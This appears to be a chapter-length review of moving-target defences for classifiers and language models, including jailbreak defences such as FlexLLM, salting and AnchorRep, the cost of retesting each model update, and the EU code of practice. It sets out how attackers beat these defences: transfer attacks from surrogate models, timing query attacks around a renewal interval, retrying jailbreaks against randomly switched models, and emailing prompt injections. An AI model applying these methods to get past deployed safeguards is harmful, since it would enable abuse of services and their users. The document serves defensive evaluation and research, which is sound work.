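Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model stores every input and does not classify any it has already seen. An attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the error rate can't rise above *r*. This was only an illustration. Honest users often submit the same input twice, attackers can change a few pixels, and someone with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once.

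Goodfellow doubted that changing the model would be enough by itself. A defence might also need to limit queries and decline doubtful requests, and adding only one of these measures might bring no measurable benefit. Its success also depends on what attackers risk when an attempt fails. Someone who tries to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with each failure, while someone testing faked images on an online detector can keep uploading them from anonymous accounts. Attackers of hosted language models face a risk somewhere in between, depending on how quickly the provider closes their accounts.

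### Replacing the models every 1,000 queries

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes two versions of a system that applies this idea to image classifiers. Morphence starts with one trained classifier and makes ten variants by adding random noise to its weights. It retrains each variant on differently altered copies of the training pictures, such as rotated or shifted ones, and trains some variants on attack pictures as well. The most confident variant answers each query. After 1,000 queries, Morphence replaces all ten with a new set.

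The second version adds a detector that sends unusual-looking pictures to the variants trained on attacks and the rest to the other variants. Here is how often this version classified attack pictures correctly, compared with a single fixed model also trained on attacks.

| Attack | Digits, fixed model | Digits, Morphence-2.0 | Photos, fixed model | Photos, Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 86% | 37% | 47% |
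| PGD | 4% | 94% | 14% | 28% |
| C&W | 0% | 92% | 1% | 45% |
| SPSA | 59% | 98% | 59% | 70% |

The first three attacks were weaker tests than they look. The researchers built them using the original classifier and then tried them on Morphence's variants, so the results show how well attacks transfer from one model to another. Only SPSA, which refines a picture step by step through repeated queries, was built using Morphence itself.

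Much of the improvement also came from the training on attack pictures and the detector. To isolate the effect of variation, the researchers tested four variants without either. On handwritten digits, accuracy against C&W rose from 0% to about 91%, but against FGSM only from 10% to about 18%. C&W makes small changes fitted closely to one model, while FGSM's cruder changes transfer easily to other models. Prompts tuned to one language model's weights and general jailbreak strategies seem to differ in much the same way.

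Amich and colleagues also tested whether attacks on old variants could be reused on new ones. They used SPSA to make attack images for the first set of variants, then sent the successful ones unchanged to the next four sets. About 87% of the digit attacks stopped working, but only 21% of the photo attacks did. Every set came from the same original classifier, and the new variants apparently weren't different enough from the old ones to break most of the photo attacks.

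Morphence also can't keep replacing sets of models faster than it trains them. If a new set takes an hour to train and the system answers ten queries a second, it can change sets at most once every 36,000 queries. A stock of ready-made sets allows faster changes only until it runs out. Large language models take far longer to train than small image classifiers, so a provider that tried this with full retraining would have to let each version answer a very large number of queries.

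### Attacks on moving malware detectors

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested Morphence and three similar defences, DeepMTD, MTDeep and StratDef. They used all four to detect malware, which was a new task for some, and tried to get malicious programs past them.

In the main test, the attacker could see only the detector's verdict on each program and didn't know that the detector changed. The attacker trained four surrogate models on these verdicts: a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. The attacker then altered a malicious program until it fooled one surrogate, checked it on the others, and sent it to the real detector only if it fooled at least three of the four. A program that fools several different surrogates is more likely to fool whichever model the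 defence is currently using.

The researchers also tried a simpler query attack without surrogates. It copies features from harmless programs into a malicious one, checking after each change whether the detector still flags it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on three collections of programs.

| Collection | Surrogate attacks, average | Surrogate attacks, highest | Query attack, average | Query attack, highest |
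|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The surrogate averages include two older methods that did worse than the one described above. The query averages include several detectors that never change, tested for comparison. The surrogate figures also count only programs that had already fooled the surrogates, so they don't show what share of all malware an attacker could get through.

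Attackers needed little information. On both Android collections, about 40% of surrogate attacks worked when the attacker had seen verdicts on just two harmless and two malicious samples. With around 100 of each, more than 80% worked against most of the defences. The Windows detectors were harder to fool this way because the attacker could only add features to a program, not remove them.

Two of the four defences hardly switched models. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, and MTDeep's selection method kept choosing the same model, so their poor results are little evidence about the effect of switching. StratDef, which did switch between models, did much better in some tests. Fewer than 1% of surrogate attacks got past it on AndroZoo, and an attack that had worked once there worked again only 65% of the time. Morphence stopped about 99% of surrogate attacks on the Windows collection.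 But the query attack often got past StratDef on AndroZoo and Morphence on Windows, and both defences did even worse when the attacker knew which features were common in harmless programs.

Rashid and Such could often tell how a defence changed its models by sending it the same program repeatedly. If the verdict changed from one try to the next, the defence was switching between models. Morphence gave the same verdict for thousands of queries and then changed it. From the timing, they estimated that it renewed its models after about 1,000 queries. Most of the query attacks needed fewer than 150 queries, so an attacker who knew the renewal interval could finish well before the next change, and re-keying helps least in that case.

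The researchers recommend using models of very different types and switching between them at times that don't depend on users' activity. They also suggest adding a way to detect attacks in progress. Language models from different companies may not differ enough, because most have similar architectures and share much of their training data.

### Choosing among several models' answers

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, applied random switching to language models. Their system sends every request to eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and several versions of Llama 2. It scores each answer and picks at random from those that score above a threshold:

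score = quality − α × toxicity.

Quality depends on whether the answer is a refusal and how closely it relates to the question. Perspective, a Google tool for spotting abusive comments, measures toxicity, and α sets the weight given to toxicity. In the reported results, the system cut the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%.

Both starting figures describe the worst result for a single attack prompt, out of only four. The 37.5% means that three of the eight models gave a harmful answer to the most successful prompt. Across all four prompts, five of the 32 answers were harmful, or about 16%.

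Random choice can't have produced the fall to 0%. If the system had picked one of the eight answers at random without scoring them, the most successful prompt would still have got a harmful answer 37.5% of the time. The scoring must have removed all the harmful answers before the random choice, so always picking the highest-scoring safe answer would also have reached 0%. The result is therefore evidence for an output filter with eight answers to choose from, and the researchers didn't test the switching separately from the filter.

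Even the filter's success is uncertain, because a filter that let half of all attacks through would still stop all four about 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could ask for harmful help in a polite, factual tone that a tool made to detect abuse would probably miss. The system also has to run eight models for every request.

### Random choice or agreement

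Without a filter, the value of random choice depends on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose that a service chooses at random among five models for each request, and that a certain jailbreak always works on one of them and never on the other four. It succeeds on 20% of tries. The chance that it has worked at least once after *n* tries is

1 − 0.8^*n*.

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 49% after three tries, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The attacker can repeat the same prompt and doesn't have to know which model is vulnerable.

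If the service had picked one of the five models at random and kept it, there would have been an 80% chance that this prompt never worked. With switching, every attacker eventually reaches the vulnerable model. The rotating operating systems described earlier had the same problem with attackers who needed only brief control.

Choosing a model at random works better against attackers who can't retry freely. If each failed try carries a 30% chance that the provider closes the account, the attacker has only a 45% chance of succeeding before losing it. Someone who plants a prompt injection in an email may get a single try at each recipient, so each recipient has an 80% chance of being safe. But if the attacker sends the email to 1,000 people, about 200 of their assistants will follow the injection.

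A provider could also assign each account to one model at random instead of choosing again for every request. An attacker with one account would then have a 20% chance of getting the vulnerable model, however many times they tried. Ten accounts would raise that chance to 89%. This takes little effort and makes existing limits on opening accounts more useful. However, an attacker might learn to recognise which model an account has and pick a prompt to match.

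A defender could instead run all five models and release an answer only if enough of them comply, much as N-variant systems compare several copies of a program. In the example, retrying the jailbreak would never work because four of the models always refuse.

Real models are less consistent. The next table assumes that each of the four resistant models complies with the attack 5% of the time, and that each of the five wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests. It also assumes that the models make these errors independently.

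| Rule | Attack succeeds, one try | Attack succeeds within ten tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one model at random | 24% | 94% | 2% |
| Answer if at least three of the five would | 1.4% | 13% | 0.01% |
| Answer only if all five would | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 9.6% |

Requiring agreement protects far better in this example, but the provider pays to run five models instead of one. The majority rule also reduces false refusals, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Real models' errors overlap, so both rules would do worse in practice.

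Rashid and Such made a similar comparison with malware detectors. They combined the verdicts of the models that StratDef switches between, using two different rules. When a single "malicious" verdict was enough to block a program, none of the surrogate attacks on the Windows collection got through. This rule also resisted query attacks better than most of the defences, but it raised many more false alarms. Majority voting gave little protection against query attacks, perhaps because one altered program could fool most of the models at once.

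### Varying how a model picks its words

Running several models is expensive, so *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier eight-model system, aims for a similar effect with one model. It varies settings that customers can control even when they only rent access to the model.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and choosing one according to those scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest-scoring words, and two others, top-k and top-p, limit how many words it considers. Each model is safer under some combinations of settings than others, so FlexLLM first tests many combinations on known attacks. For each request, it then picks one at random, favouring the safer ones. It also varies the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, by drawing on a collection of prompts that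 ChatGPT has reworded.

The researchers tested FlexLLM on five small open models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, against four kinds of attack. They report that it lowered the attack success rate from 74% to as little as 0% and was the best of seven defences on three of the models. Their attacker develops prompts on a surrogate model without access to the target, so the tests don't cover an attacker who adjusts a prompt after seeing how the protected service responds.

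Here too, the benefit may come more from choosing safer settings than from changing them. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time with one combination of settings and 15% with another. A service that alternates between them at random lets the attack through 10% of the time, while one that always uses the safer combination lets it through 5%. Random switching can't be safer than always using the safest combination against an attacker who sends a fixed prompt. It could help only against attackers who tune their prompts to particular settings, and a prompt that works with most settings would defeat it.

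Raising the temperature can also help or hurt the defender. Suppose a model can begin its answer only by agreeing or refusing, and a jailbreak makes agreement 88% likely at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, agreement becomes 73% likely. But if the model would refuse a plain harmful request 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would refuse only 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, so the request's chance of success rises from 12% to 27%. The attacker can also repeat the jailbreak, and two tries at 73% succeed at least once 93% of the time.

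### Giving each deployment its own refusals

Many companies build services on the same open model with few changes, so one jailbreak may work on all of them. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a defence that Sophos, a security company, presented in 2025. The defence is called salting, after a way of protecting passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and attackers can prepare large tables of common passwords and their scrambled forms. If each site adds its own random text, called a salt, to passwords before scrambling them, a table prepared for one site won't work on another.

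Salting a language model changes how it refuses harmful requests. A model's internal numbers differ between harmful and harmless prompts in a fairly consistent way, which researchers call the refusal direction. The text that GCG adds to a harmful prompt moves these numbers along this direction, closer to those for a harmless prompt. Sophos salted models by retraining them to keep refusing harmful requests while penalising them for relying on the original direction.

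The test replayed 300 GCG prompts that had all worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. The salted models scored about the same as before on a general knowledge test.

Sophos also tried ordinary changes to Llama 2, which tell us more about normal turnover. Roughly 40% to 60% of the old prompts still worked after Sophos retrained the model on the same data without the salting penalty, or changed its system prompt. On these figures, the extra training alone broke about half of the prompts, and the penalty broke nearly all the rest. A small routine update may therefore leave an attacker with half of even the most fragile kind of prompt, though an update designed to break such prompts can remove nearly all of them.

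Vörös reports no attack developed against a salted model and leaves more robust attacks such as AutoDAN and TAP to future work. An adaptive attacker could run GCG again on a salted copy, which might be just as easy to break, since salting moves the refusal direction without necessarily making refusals harder to overcome.

The comparison to passwords has a more basic problem. Each website uses a different salt, but all the reported tests compare a salted model with the unsalted original. Vörös suspects that salting effectively reverses the refusal direction. If it always does, two companies that salt the same model could have similar refusals, and an attack made on one might work on the other. To show that each deployment gets its own protection, researchers would have to salt several copies separately and test whether attacks made on one work on the others.

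### Training a model to differ from others

Attacks tend to transfer better between similar models, so a provider might protect a model by making it less like the ones attackers use as surrogates. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The method changes a model only once, before release.

The researchers choose a second model, the anchor, and give both models the same harmful prompts. For each model, they record which prompts produce similar internal numbers. They compare the two patterns with a score called CKA, which is 1 when the patterns match and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. They then train the first model to lower this score. The training also steers it towards refusing harmful prompts and keeps its behaviour on harmless ones close to what it was. It uses only 30 harmful prompts and no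 jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

In a test of the result, each model received 2,000 GCG prompts made on 20 different models. Between 0% and 1.1% of the transferred prompts worked on the trained models. The largest improvement was on Mistral, where the rate had been 36%.

It is less clear that the attacks failed because the models were different. The researchers retrained Mistral several times, varying the strength of the push away from the anchor, including a run with no push.

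| Strength of push | Transferred attacks that worked | Change in wrongful refusals, percentage points | Similarity to anchor, harmful prompts | Similarity to anchor, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +32.4 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.18 | 0% | +76.4 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 (the one they chose) | 1.1% | +4.1 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Without any push away from the anchor, refusal training alone stopped every transferred attack, even though the model stayed fairly similar to the anchor. But the model then refused far too many legitimate requests. The push alone also stopped nearly all attacks, but at that strength it garbled answers to harmless prompts. Combining the two at the right strength produced a usable model. These results make a good case for the method, but they don't show how much of the protection comes from dissimilarity.

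Unlike the other language-model designs described here, AnchorRep has been tested against adaptive attackers. The researchers ran five kinds of attack against each trained model, giving the attacker full access to its weights. Success rates fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and attack and rose in none. Four of those 21 drops were 4 percentage points or less, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts each.

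Averaged over the five models, success rates fell by 26 percentage points for AutoDAN, 22 for GCG and 17 for PAIR, but only 5 for TAP. On Llama 3, TAP still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50%. This matters for hosted services because an attacker can use TAP with only a model's answers, without its weights. An attack that alters the model's internal numbers still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, but nobody can do that through a hosted service.

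The defended models sometimes respond to a jailbreak with fluent text that offers no real help, such as a description of an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues checked apparent jailbreaks by hand and didn't count these as successes. A replay test based on the non-refusal rate would count them, so it could miss much of the protection.

A provider could try using its outgoing model as the anchor when it trains the successor. That would address the main weakness of ordinary turnover, that a new model often shares its predecessor's flaws. The researchers didn't test this, and they found that anchors from the defended model's own family protected it less than anchors from other families.

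## What frequent updates cost in testing

A new model also makes much of what defenders know out of date. Their safety scores and list of known weaknesses describe the old version. A filter tuned to the old model's answers may block too much or too little of what the new one writes. Customers have to rerun their own tests, and some will fail. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, which could break software that expects the plain result.

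Attackers and defenders don't lose equally. An attacker needs only one working prompt, while a defender has to check every kind of harm again.

### How far scores move between versions

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how quickly safety scores go out of date. They tested three successive versions of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each version answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

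Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points between consecutive versions. The table breaks this down by benchmark, using the scores Fan and colleagues report for each version.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change, points | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answering questions without relying on social stereotypes | 14.6 | 30.3% to 65.0% (Gemma 2 to Gemma 3) |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over popular misconceptions | 8.1 | 51.3% to 24.7% (Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5) |
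| XSTest | Telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar | 6.5 | 64.2% to 77.8% (Gemma 1 to Gemma 2) |
| ToxiGen | Recognising hateful statements | 6.4 | 56.8% to 69.8% (Yi 1.5, small to larger) |
| CrowS-Pairs | Choosing the less stereotyped of two sentences | 4.5 | 50.5% to 58.3% (Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2) |

Newer versions were not reliably better. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines.

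Some of the movement in scores is noise, because 200 questions give only a rough score. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that all three versions of a family had the same true score on each benchmark, and simulated the audit 5,000 times. The simulated scores moved by 2.2 points on average, and that average exceeded 3.3 points in only one simulation in 1,000. The real movement was 3.6 times the simulated average.

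The simulation treats the three wordings as independent tests, which they aren't. If a model always gave the same answer to all three, the noise would be √3 times as large, or about 3.8 points, which is still less than half the real figure.

The result also holds when the analysis changes. Leaving out any one benchmark gives an average between 6.4 and 8.9 points, and leaving out any one family gives 6.9 to 9.4. Counting unreadable answers as wrong raises the average to 8.9. Five of the eight version changes kept the model the same size, and those averaged 7.7 points, so growth in size isn't the main explanation.

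The audit covered only 12 small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters and the newest being Gemma 3. Fan and colleagues modified four of the benchmarks, and they warn against applying the figures to commercial models without measuring those models too.

None of the five benchmarks involves jailbreaks, either. Mitra found Gemma 3 easier to attack than Gemma 2, but its score was only 1.5 points higher on ToxiGen and 0.8 points lower on XSTest, so anyone relying on those two benchmarks would have missed the change. A provider therefore has to repeat the attacks as well as the benchmarks.

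### How many attacks a retest needs

Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time on the old version, and a tester wants to know whether the rate has doubled to 4% on the new one. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance (the test's power) of noticing a real one. The number of independent attempts needed on each version is roughly

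*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 2% and 4%, the square bracket is 0.058 and the denominator is 0.0004, which gives about 1,140 attempts.

The number depends heavily on how safe the model was to begin with.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts per version |
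|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

As a provider's safeguards improve, it needs more and more attempts to notice that the risk has doubled.

A program can send 1,140 prompts in an afternoon, but writing that many different attacks and checking the answers takes much longer. A team that can make and grade 100 independent attempts per working day needs 12 working days. With monthly releases, the team finishes a little over halfway to the next version, but with fortnightly releases, the next version comes out before the team has a result.

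The team could instead divide the same monthly effort among more versions. Its chance of noticing the doubling would then fall from 80% to about 51% with 570 attempts on each fortnightly release, or to about 29% with 285 attempts on each weekly release.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A tester who checks seven categories of harm separately at the 5% significance level can expect about four false alarms a year with monthly releases and about nine with fortnightly ones, and someone has to investigate each one.

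Gradual decline is even harder to catch. If the success rate grows by a fifth with each release, it doubles in about four releases. But a test with 1,140 attempts has only about a 10% chance of detecting any one of these increases, such as from 2% to 2.4%. Testers should therefore compare each new version with one from several releases ago as well as with its predecessor.

All these figures assume independent attempts, and most attack collections contain many related prompts. If a tester puts ten requests into the same role-play template, a new model that recognises the template may refuse all ten. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

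1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs about 4,200 prompts instead of 1,140. If prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together, the tester needs 11,400, because each template counts only once.

Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where every attack that worked on the old version still works, about 390 prompts are enough. The saving disappears if the old attacks mostly fail and different ones succeed, which is roughly what happened between generations of Gemma. It also doesn't apply to fresh attacks, which differ from one version to the next.

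### Renewing a stale set of attacks

A fixed set of attacks makes versions easy to compare, but it becomes less informative with age. Once the prompts are public, they can end up in a new model's training data, and a provider can train the model to refuse them. The model's score then improves even if new prompts work as well as before.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to replace the whole set with little human work. They start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run several automated attack methods, including TAP, against four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then try every prompt on all four models and keep the 500 that work on the most models. To renew the benchmark, a tester runs the procedure again with any newer models and attack methods added.

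Selecting the prompts made them much more effective. On ten models not used to build the set, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the pool and 18.4% for plain HarmBench requests. The set also worked on larger and newer models, including OpenAI's o1, where it succeeded more than 60% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and a set built on small open models would probably do worse against the filters that now protect leading services.

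A very strong set of prompts can make models harder to compare, because scores bunch together when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. The 500 strongest prompts clearly separated 71% of the pairs of models. When the researchers instead chose the best prompts for each request in turn, average success fell to 73.3%, but the set separated 84% of the pairs. It also covered all 200 requests, while the strongest set left out more than a fifth of them.

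Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts and ranked the ten models again. The rank correlation with the first set was 0.822, which means 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order. A renewed set can therefore usually show which of two models is safer. But that isn't enough to compare this month's score with last month's, because the new set may be stronger or weaker than the old one.

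| | Old attack set | New attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 20% |
| New version | 5% | 15% |

The new version did better than the old one on both sets, but a tester who ran only the old set on the old version and the new set on the new version would see a rise from 10% to 15% and conclude that the model had become less safe. To detect the improvement, the tester needs three new runs instead of one, or 3,420 attempts instead of 1,140, and has to finish them before the provider withdraws the old version.

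*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, likewise recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. It adds a simple measure of change,

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)],

which is the share of requests *x* for which the two versions produce a different kind of outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal. Suppose that the old version answered 20 of 1,000 attack prompts and the new version answers a different 20. The success rate is 2% both times, but *D* is 4%, and those 40 prompts tell the defender where to look.

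Some of those differences may be random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which a single version of GPT gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers asked the same questions twice. Running the old version twice, as in a replay test, shows how much of *D* is due to chance.

### Changes behind a fixed name

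Testers can retest after every update only if they know when updates happen. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, simulated long conversations with users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Like chat-latest, that name can point to different snapshots over time. The first safety result would have misled anyone who relied on it two months later.

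The researchers also found that models behaved differently on the ChatGPT website than through the programming interface that most testers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the interface as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller.

Even when a name should refer to one fixed model, the model behind it may change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to check for changes, using the probabilities that some services report for a model's most likely next words. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and watched for lasting shifts in these probabilities. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents per model per year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on their own models, the researchers could detect a single step of extra training.

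The researchers identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which outside companies often host. They detected none in 19 OpenAI models over a combined 6.9 years of observation, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per model per year. When they asked about suspected changes, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

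The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It could also miss a new safeguard classifier, since a separate filter is unlikely to flag the letter "x". To detect changes in filters and refusals, testers have to send requests that might trigger them. Dai, Lurie and colleagues do this with AI Watchman, which tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues, and they found signs of policy changes that companies had not announced.

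Customers can avoid some of this by pinning, which means calling a dated snapshot instead of a general model name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked how well nine providers support pinning and whether outsiders can match a published safety test to the model in service.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
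| Document how to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| List the snapshot behind each general name | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that they tested | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model in service is the one tested | 0 |

DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases in 19 months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names the version it tested, but some of its figures come from other internal versions. Six of the nine providers also have terms of service that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking, which makes it riskier for outsiders to test specific versions themselves.

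It is technically possible to link a test result to the exact model tested. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model with a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that nothing has changed. But such a code might not cover everything around the model. Providers can change filters, standing instructions and the rules that route requests while the snapshot stays the same, so pinning a snapshot doesn't keep an attack success rate constant.

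### Testing time and the European rules

The European Union has the most detailed rules on when a provider must reassess a changed model. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

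The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute republishes, requires a provider to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and to explain in a report why the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation, such as further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, new tools, or a serious incident. If the cause is a change the provider deliberately made to the model, the provider must complete a new assessment before releasing that change.

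Every six months, providers also have to update the reports on their most capable models. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. In the last case, they also don't need outside testers.

To qualify, a model must score no higher than the older one on tests of dangerous and general capabilities, apart from minor increases. It must also introduce no new risk scenario and have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. These conditions make sense for a small update, but a version that is no more capable may still be easier to jailbreak, which the required scores don't measure. A provider that hasn't run fresh attacks may not know about the difference. The code does tell providers to allow a wide safety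 margin for such uncertainty.

Much also depends on what counts as a "material" change. Abraham and Bucknall object that rules of this kind seldom set a measurable threshold and mostly cover the model rather than the whole system that users deal with. They propose three triggers. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full reassessment, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and any change to filters, instructions or routing would go into a public log. Providers could still tune their models to the tests that set off the triggers, so some of those tests would have to change regularly or stay secret.

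The code also gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most evaluations of serious risks. Four of the nine gaps between the Gemini and GPT releases listed earlier were shorter than that, including the seven days between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. This doesn't prove that anyone cut testing short, since a company can test two versions at once and small updates may need less time. But a team that must test every release for four weeks can't keep up with a release every three weeks unless its tests overlap.

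Late changes shorten the useful time further. UK AISI could not check the final safeguards for GPT-5.5, so the earlier hours of testing covered only the earlier safeguards. A provider can avoid this by freezing the model and its filters before the last round of tests, but the release would come later.

### When replacement shouldn't wait

None of this justifies keeping a model in service despite a known serious weakness so that its scores stay comparable. If a provider no longer considers a model's risks acceptable, the code requires it to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

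Developers can also test a fix for a serious weakness quickly, because a large drop in an attack's success rate takes few attempts to detect. Suppose a known attack works 60% of the time on the current model and 5% of the time on its replacement. Thirty independent attempts on each would almost certainly reveal the difference. The 1,140 attempts are for detecting smaller changes, such as a rare failure that has become twice as common.

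Waiting for that fuller test keeps the old model in use for longer. If attackers use the known attack 100 times a day, they would get about 1,680 harmful answers from the old model during another four weeks of testing, compared with 140 from the new one. The delay is worthwhile only if the replacement might have an unknown weakness that would do more damage than those 1,540 extra harmful answers. That is possible if the replacement is a new generation with much greater abilities, but unlikely if it is the same model with a narrow repair.

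A provider can therefore release a narrow repair after briefly testing it against the known attack and a sample of others, then run the full test while the new version is in use. When the provider plans to move to a new generation of model, it is safer to repair the filter on the current model first, which preserves most of the existing test results, and to test the replacement for the full four weeks.

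Customers who have pinned the weak version are harder to handle, because attackers may be able to use that version too. The provider can immediately put the repaired filter in front of it and give customers a short, fixed period to rerun their tests and switch versions.
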